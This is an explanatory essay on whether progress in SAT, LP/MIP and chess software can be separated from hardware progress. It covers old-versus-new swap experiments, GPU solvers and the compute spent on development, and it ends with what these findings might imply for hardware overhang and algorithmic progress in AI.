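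| Network problem | Imitated Pentium III | Real Pentium III |
|---|---|---|
| netlarge6 | 170 s | 329 s |
| 16_n14 | 954 s | 1,369 s |
| road_flow_07_TX_a | 3,898 s | 4,370 s |
| square15 | 1,452 s | 1,192 s |

The imitation is almost twice as fast as the real computer on the first problem and about a fifth slower on the last.

A slowed modern computer also keeps its large caches, which probably favors new programs. If small caches caused MapleSat19's poor performance on the 1999 computer, a slowed modern computer would have hidden most of it.

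Limiting nodes instead of time shows how well an engine plays after searching a given number of positions, but not how long an old computer would take to search them. That time depends on which instructions the processor supports and how well the program uses them. A 2020 change to Stockfish's neural-network code doubled its speed on a Pentium III, so an experimenter who had set the node limit from the earlier speed would have given the engine only half the nodes it could search.

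Slowing a modern computer to imitate an old one has practical advantages. Running 200 formulas at 15 minutes each can occupy an old single-core computer for 50 hours per solver. Old computers can also introduce errors. The Pentium III in the SAT experiment had no error-correcting memory, and Fichte and colleagues warn that memory errors could have affected the results. Researchers can play thousands of games or test dozens of solvers on a slowed modern computer. They could then check the imitation's accuracy with a few runs on a real old computer.

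### Programs for graphics processors

A graphics processor (GPU) performs the same calculation on thousands of numbers at once. The graphics cards of the 1990s could draw images but not run general programs, so a program designed for a modern GPU, such as Leela Chess Zero, has no suitable hardware on a computer of that time.

As of 2020, Koch and colleagues knew of no leading LP or MIP solver that used a GPU. GPUs work best on tables with few zeros, but the tables in these problems are mostly zeros. The simplex method also suits GPUs poorly. *A GPU-accelerated Nonlinear Branch-and-Bound Framework for Sparse Linear Models* (2026) explains that developers have optimized it to run one step after another on an ordinary processor.

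Newer LP solvers use *first-order methods*. These start with a rough plan, multiply it by the table of constraints to see which it violates, adjust the plan, and repeat. Each multiplication consists of many independent sums, which a GPU can calculate at the same time. The answer is approximate, but more repetitions make it more accurate.

These methods have made GPUs competitive for LP. *GPU-Accelerated Algorithm Hedging for Linear and Quadratic Programming* (2026) tested solvers on 49 of Mittelmann's LPs at two levels of accuracy. At one level, Gurobi's interior-point method on a CPU was 4.1 times slower than the paper's GPU solver and solved 42 of the problems. At the other, it was 2.4 times slower and solved 38.

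The gains can be much larger on huge problems. Deza, Dey and Van Hentenryck (2026), in *Distributed Linear Programming on GPU Clusters at Extreme Scale*, solved an LP with 1.185 billion variables in 9.9 minutes on eight GPUs. An earlier study took 21.06 hours on ordinary processors, about 128 times as long. The two studies used different programs and different computers, so the comparison does not show how much each contributed.

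GPUs have made less difference to integer programming. *Batched First-Order Methods for Parallel LP Solving in MIP* (2026) used a GPU to solve many of the small LPs that arise during branching. On most MIPLIB 2017 problems, the simplex method on 28 CPU cores was faster. *PaNGEA* (2026) describes work that moves parts of branch and bound to the GPU, but treats a solver designed entirely for GPUs as a future step.

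GPUs are already useful for finding good plans without proving them to be the best. *GPU-Accelerated Primal Heuristics for Mixed Integer Programming* (Çördük, Sielski and colleagues, 2025) reports finding plans that satisfy all the constraints for 221 of the 240 MIPLIB 2017 benchmark problems. *CHAP* (2026) combines a GPU with an ordinary processor. On a set of hard problems with a five-minute limit, it found plans for 47, compared with 45 for the virtual best commercial solver.

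A swap does not capture any of these gains, because the old solver cannot use the new computer's GPU and the old computer has no GPU for the new solver to use. One could run a first-order method on a Pentium III's CPU, but it might well be slower than the simplex programs of the time. The swap would then make LP software appear to have got worse, even though the new method allows LP solvers to make good use of modern hardware.

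### Rules for a fair swap

No published experiment meets all of these conditions, although the SAT experiment comes closest.

- **Programs:** Choose the old programs by their results at the time, and name any leading ones that are missing. Check every answer.
- **Compilers:** Run each old program both as the original binary and recompiled, and report the difference separately. Repair faults, but leave the solving method alone.
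- **Tuning:** Compile the new program for the old processor without redesigning it. If someone adapts it to the old computer, treat the result as a separate entry.
- **Computers:** Use a real computer of the period with a typical amount of memory, and a modern one that is equally ordinary for its time. Fichte and colleagues decided against AMD processors costing about €7,000 each, partly because few researchers have access to them. Use a slowed modern computer only after checking it against the old one.
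- **Problems:** Choose the problems before finding out which ones fit in the old computer's memory. Report the results both with and without those that do not fit.
- **Scoring:** Decide in advance whether to measure the time for one problem or the number of problems solved in a day, since this determines whether extra cores count.
- **Combinations:** Test all four combinations of program and computer. If the new program can use a GPU, run it on the new computer both with and without one.

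## Could the new software have been made without the new hardware?

Probably only part of the new software could have been made without the new hardware. A swap runs a new program on an old computer, but programmers used fast computers to make that program. *Development compute* is the computing used to design, test, tune or train a program, as distinct from the computing used to run it. A swap limits the computing used to run the program but not the development compute, so some gains that seem to come from software may have depended on modern hardware.

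The chess programmers who argued about Fritz and Rybka imagined two kinds of time travel. In Bob and Don's thread, Hyatt pictured someone from ten years ago buying a modern program and taking it home. Dailey, in the same thread, pictured a programmer going back with only what he knows now. He bet that nothing this programmer wrote would beat what people could get by waiting a couple of years for computers to double in speed. A swap tests Hyatt's version, because it gives the old computer a finished program.

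### Endgame tables and neural networks

An endgame table lists every position with a few pieces left on the board and records whether it is a win, a loss or a draw. A computer works out these results once, backwards from the final positions, and an engine can then look them up instead of searching. This lets a small machine use work done by a large one. Lichess' *7 piece syzygy tablebases are complete* describes the two machines that produced the tables for seven pieces, one of which had more than 1 TB of memory and could run 384 threads at once.

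*Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*, by hippke, estimates that endgame tables are worth about 50 Elo and that the seven-piece set takes up 140 TB. Measured gains are smaller. *Useful data*, a page from the Stockfish developers' wiki, puts the gain from six-piece tables at 15.8 Elo for Stockfish 8 and only 2.7 for Stockfish 15. The drop came with version 12, the first with a neural network, presumably because the network already judges most endgames well. For version 17.1, Uski's *Brand-new Stockfish tablebase test* quotes a gain of about one point over 50,000 games, within the margin of error. Uski's *7 piece tablebase gain for Stockfish* quotes a gain of about two points from tables held entirely in memory, though another participant thought these were the six-piece tables.

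Endgame tables therefore explain very little of the progress in chess engines, and hippke's comparison of Stockfish 3 and 13 used neither these tables nor opening books.

Neural networks matter more. *Introducing NNUE evaluation* reports that Stockfish gained about 93 points over 60,000 games when its developers first evaluated positions with a network in 2020. In the very fast games reported in *Useful data*, version 12 is 174 points stronger than version 11, which the Stockfish team attributes to the network and the accompanying tuning. In the developers' own tests, Stockfish 13 is 631 points stronger than Stockfish 3, so the network may account for 15% to 28% of that lead. hippke measured a 32-fold software factor between those two versions. The network's share of that factor is unknown, but some of the factor certainly came from compute used in development.

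The network runs on an ordinary processor, but training it takes far more computing. The Stockfish team trains its newest networks on more than 100 billion positions that Leela Chess Zero has evaluated, and Leela normally needs a graphics processor to run well. In the discussion with Zhukov, Thorsten Czub called Stockfish's networks a side effect of Leela's use of graphics processors. The networks' design came from programs for shogi, a Japanese relative of chess, but much of the knowledge in the current networks comes from Leela.

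### Billions of test games

Even an engine without a neural network can depend on modern computers for much of its strength. Stockfish's developers test each proposed change by playing tens of thousands of games against an earlier version on Fishtest, a system that runs on volunteers' computers. When version 16 was released, the Stockfish team reported that Fishtest could use tens of thousands of processor cores. By June 2026, according to the Wikipedia article *Stockfish (chess)*, Fishtest had played more than 10 billion games and used more than 20,200 years of processor time. Stockfish gained 120 Elo in Fishtest's first twelve months.

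The developers need so many games because most changes are small. If half the games end in a draw, distinguishing a 2 Elo improvement from chance takes about 60,000 games, while a 20 Elo improvement takes about 600.

Fishtest's totals average about 64 seconds of processor time per game. A 75 MHz Pentium is roughly 720 times slower than a modern core, so it would need almost 13 hours per game to search as many positions. Testing a 20-point improvement would take it about ten months, and testing a 2-point improvement almost 90 years. A programmer in 1995 could have found the big improvements with a few computers and enough time, but had no practical way to collect hundreds of small ones.

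Hyatt worked in a similar way on a smaller scale. He explained in Bob and Don's thread that he used clusters of 256 and 540 processors to measure the effect of small changes, not to make Crafty search faster.

Solver developers also depend on large test runs. In the SAT Museum, the 2022 solver Kissat left 1,425 of the 5,355 anniversary formulas unsolved after 5,000 seconds each. Those failures alone took 82 days of processor time, for one version of one solver. On a computer 20 times slower, the same search would take four and a half years. These figures measure the processor time testing takes, not how many more formulas a solver can solve because of it. A developer who tries a new rule and tunes its settings on the same runs cannot easily tell whether the rule or the tuning produced the gain.

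### Would the new methods have worked on slow computers?

Hyatt made the stronger claim that some methods work only on fast hardware. In Bob and Don's thread, he divided progress into hardware, software, and software features that only better hardware made possible, and he attributed the last group to hardware.

His main example was the *null move*, a way of skipping unpromising lines. The program passes its turn and searches the resulting position less deeply than usual. If it is still well ahead after giving its opponent a free move, it skips the full search, on the assumption that a real move would be even better. R is the number of turns the program cuts from the shallower search. In a search five turns deep, the pass takes up one turn and R = 2 removes two more, leaving only two turns in which to detect a threat.

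Hyatt said in the same thread that he had tried this in 1995, and that a program searching five turns deep with R = 2 became almost blind to tactics. He expected R = 3 to fail badly on a 60 MHz Pentium. He found that removing the null move on modern hardware lowered Crafty's rating by about 40 Elo, a ninth of the 360 points that separated the 1995 and 2010 versions.

Uri Blass replied that Hyatt's results showed R = 3 working in very fast games on modern computers, so it should also work in tournament games on a slow Pentium, where the program has much more time for each move. Hyatt answered that on a sufficiently slow machine, the method fails at any time limit. That is surely true of the computers of 1970, but Blass was interested only in those from 1993 onwards.

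The argument resumed years later in *Computer chess progress over say the last 20 years?* between Hyatt (posting as bob) and Ronald de Man (posting as syzygy). Hyatt's test games gave Crafty about half a second per move, enough to search about 3 million nodes. Blass pointed out that a computer searching 30,000 nodes per second reaches 3 million in 100 seconds, and that championship games used to allow more time than that per move. De Man concluded that whatever succeeds in today's fastest test games would have worked equally well on computers 100 times slower, given 100 times as long per move.

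Hyatt objected that nobody checks which methods an engine should drop in very fast games, since playing such games well is not the goal. He gave the example of singular extensions, which make the engine search a move more deeply when it is much better than every alternative. Blass answered that these work in fast games, at least in Stockfish, whose developers accept only changes that pass a fast test.

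Some small experiments support Blass and de Man. In bob's thread, a programmer limited the modern engine Rodent II to 32,768 nodes per second, and it scored 52% against Comet B68, an older engine running 10 to 11 times as fast. In the same thread, bnemias ran Stockfish 6 on a home modem with 16 MB of memory, at about 4,200 nodes per second. It scored 12.5 points out of 14 against MChess, a 1990s engine searching about 300,000 nodes per second on a modern computer. The match was short, and the two engines count nodes differently, but a program whose methods needed fast hardware should have done much worse.

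De Man's argument shows that the new methods would have run well on old computers, but not that anyone could have perfected them there. De Man himself wrote that faster hardware allowed programmers to tune engines in very fast games. A programmer tuning an engine for tournament play in 1995 would have had to play tournament-length games, a few at a time.

How to classify such gains is partly a matter of definition. In Bob and Don's thread, Laskos counted adapting programs to faster computers as software progress. Kominek thought that no one could fully separate hardware progress from software progress, because each drives the other. In the discussion with Zhukov, he compared the machines used to develop Stockfish to a supercomputer, and wrote that today's engine would not exist if its authors could only have developed it on phones.

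### Why Christiano chose Stockfish 8

In *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?*, Christiano asked experimenters to leave out endgame tables, opening books and learned evaluations if producing them took more computing than was available to the makers of the old engine. He asked anyone who could not remove them to at least measure their effect, and warned that including them could greatly overstate the returns to human research.

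He first proposed a recent championship version of Stockfish as the new engine. After a reader pointed out that versions from 12 onwards use a neural network, he replied that he had meant an earlier one. The comparison he later reported used Stockfish 8, which has a handwritten evaluation.

Using Stockfish 8 avoids the neural network, but its developers still tuned it with test games. Fishtest had been running those games since 2013, so by the time Stockfish 8 came out in 2016, the tuning had used far more computing than any team had in 1995. The fiftyfold saving that Christiano found at the 1995 level still includes the benefit of that tuning.

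A factor of 50 is between five and six doublings of computer speed, or about eleven years' progress at one doubling every two years. Dailey had bet on a couple of years. But his traveller carried only knowledge, so he could lose the bet only if most of the factor of 50 came from ideas rather than tuning.

### An experiment with an old development budget

An experimenter could settle this question by limiting both the development and the running of the new software to the computing power of the old era. This would take surprisingly little computing time today. Suppose a team in 1995 had ten Pentiums for two years. A single modern core can do the same amount of work in about ten days. At 64 seconds a game, that allows about 13,700 games, enough to test about twenty changes worth 20 Elo each.

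The experiment could start from Stockfish 8 or 11, neither of which has a network. The experimenter would replace the values that Fishtest has tuned, such as the bonus for a safe king, with round numbers that a good player might guess. A team would then retune the engine within the ten-day budget. The team could also train a small network, as long as producing the training data and training the network both fit within that budget.

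Finally, both the original and the retuned engine would play Fritz with the speed and memory of a 1995 computer. Suppose the original matches Fritz with 1/50 of the computing Fritz uses, and the retuned engine needs 1/20. Ideas would then account for a factor of 20, and the extra development compute for the remaining factor of 2.5.

The team would still benefit from some earlier development compute, because it would know which ideas had succeeded, and programmers learned that partly by playing billions of games. The result would therefore show what Dailey's traveller could achieve, but overstate what a team in 1995 could have discovered unaided. The same design would work for SAT and MIP solvers, with a limit on test runs instead of games.

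### What chess might imply about AI

In *Measuring hardware overhang*, hippke uses chess to argue that existing computers may be able to support much better AI than they do now. Based on Stockfish's strength at the speed of a 486, hippke infers that future algorithms will probably make 100 to 1,000 times better use of today's hardware. Neural networks already take far more computing to create than to run. If the same were true of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's, its makers could run it on many ordinary computers as soon as they had built it, and its influence could grow very quickly.

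The post also gives two reasons the overhang might be smaller. Neural networks such as Leela's are less suited to slow computers than Stockfish 8 is, and if AGI requires special chips, the many older computers would be useless to it.

The compute needed to develop the software also limits the argument. The 486 could have played at Kasparov's level in 1994, but programmers produced the software needed to show this only after two decades of faster computers. Someone who already had the finished program could have exploited this overhang in 1994, but a better research team without it might not have been able to.

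Christiano drew a different lesson from the chess results. If AI systems came to do much of the research, one project might get far ahead of its rivals in software. His factor of 50 suggests that a project with a twenty-year lead would need about one-fiftieth as much computing to get the same results.

Readers of Christiano's request doubted that chess could show this. One thought that chess is atypical because researchers study it for its steady progress. In other fields, a single discovery can cut the necessary computing by many orders of magnitude, and in some, nearly all progress comes from hardware. Christiano replied that he knew of very few such sudden leaps on problems that people cared about at the time. He agreed that board games are unusual because they had an obvious starting point, but thought that evidence from several fields, including SAT solving and factoring large numbers,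 was better than none. He also described machine learning as "a slow accumulation of little tricks", much like chess programming.

Another reader objected that the strongest Go engines depend on neural networks that nobody could have trained on old computers. KataGo plays at a strong amateur level on a single core even when it examines only one continuation per move, while older programs cannot reach that level even on large clusters. The reader attributed most of this improvement to hardware that made training practical. Christiano answered that the question was how much performance rises with research effort. If doubling the effort had similar effects in several fields, he would expect a similar effect for neural networks.

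### Do gains in machine learning grow with scale?

Experiments on language models now provide more direct evidence. An earlier study estimated that better algorithms reduced the computing needed to train a language model of given quality by a factor of 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, investigated which inventions produced this gain. The computing they count is development compute, because it is used to train a model, not to run it.

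The researchers first took a small modern model and replaced one component at a time with an older version. Most of the newer components had reduced the computing needed by less than a factor of two. Together, all the changes tested reduced it by a factor of 7.9, although multiplying their separate gains would have predicted 21.7.

They then trained an old design, the LSTM, and a new one, the Transformer, at a range of sizes up to 29 million parameters (adjustable numbers). The LSTM reads a text word by word and carries a summary forward, while the Transformer, introduced in 2017, can refer back directly to any earlier word. To reach a modest level of accuracy, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computing as the Transformer, and to reach a higher level it needed 29 times as much. As they grew, an early and a modern Transformer improved at nearly the same rate, so the smaller inventions since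 2017 seem to help by about the same factor at every size.

Gundlach and colleagues extend these trends to the computing typical of notable models in 2023, about 1.3 × 10^22 arithmetic operations, and estimate a total gain of 3,360 times over the LSTM. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of that gain comes from two changes whose benefit grows with the amount of computing. One is the switch to Transformers. The other is a better rule for dividing computing between a larger model and more training text. They calculated the effect of this rule instead of measuring it.

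The factor of 3,360 is much less certain than the measurements, because it comes from extrapolating from very small models to large ones. A slightly different trend for LSTMs would change it considerably, and researchers have spent far less effort finding the best settings for large LSTMs than for large Transformers. The experiments also did not test improvements in training data.

At the small scale of 10^16 arithmetic operations, Gundlach and colleagues put the gain from algorithms at about 20 times, compared with 32 times for a decade of hardware progress. On those figures, an old method on a new computer would beat a new method on an old one. At the scale of 2023, the new method would win easily. Newer chess engines also have a larger advantage when they have more time to compute. According to *Useful data*, Stockfish 14 needs about 6 times as long as Stockfish 17 to play equally well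 in games of ten seconds a side, but 16 times as long in games of a minute.

These results count against Christiano's description of machine learning, since a single change of design accounts for 72% of the estimated gain on a logarithmic scale. But they support his distinction between better software and software that is better adapted to big computers. Gundlach and colleagues add that an invention better adapted to big computers may look unimpressive in a small test, so researchers without large computers might never notice its value. Hyatt had a similar experience with the null move in 1995.

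Algorithms might continue to improve even if computers stopped improving. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, suggest that researchers may have found methods suited to large scales because they expected computing power to keep growing. If it were fixed, people or AI systems might look for methods that make better use of small training runs, as university laboratories already do to some extent. The experiments with LSTMs and Transformers cannot rule this out, because all the methods they compared were developed while computing budgets were growing.
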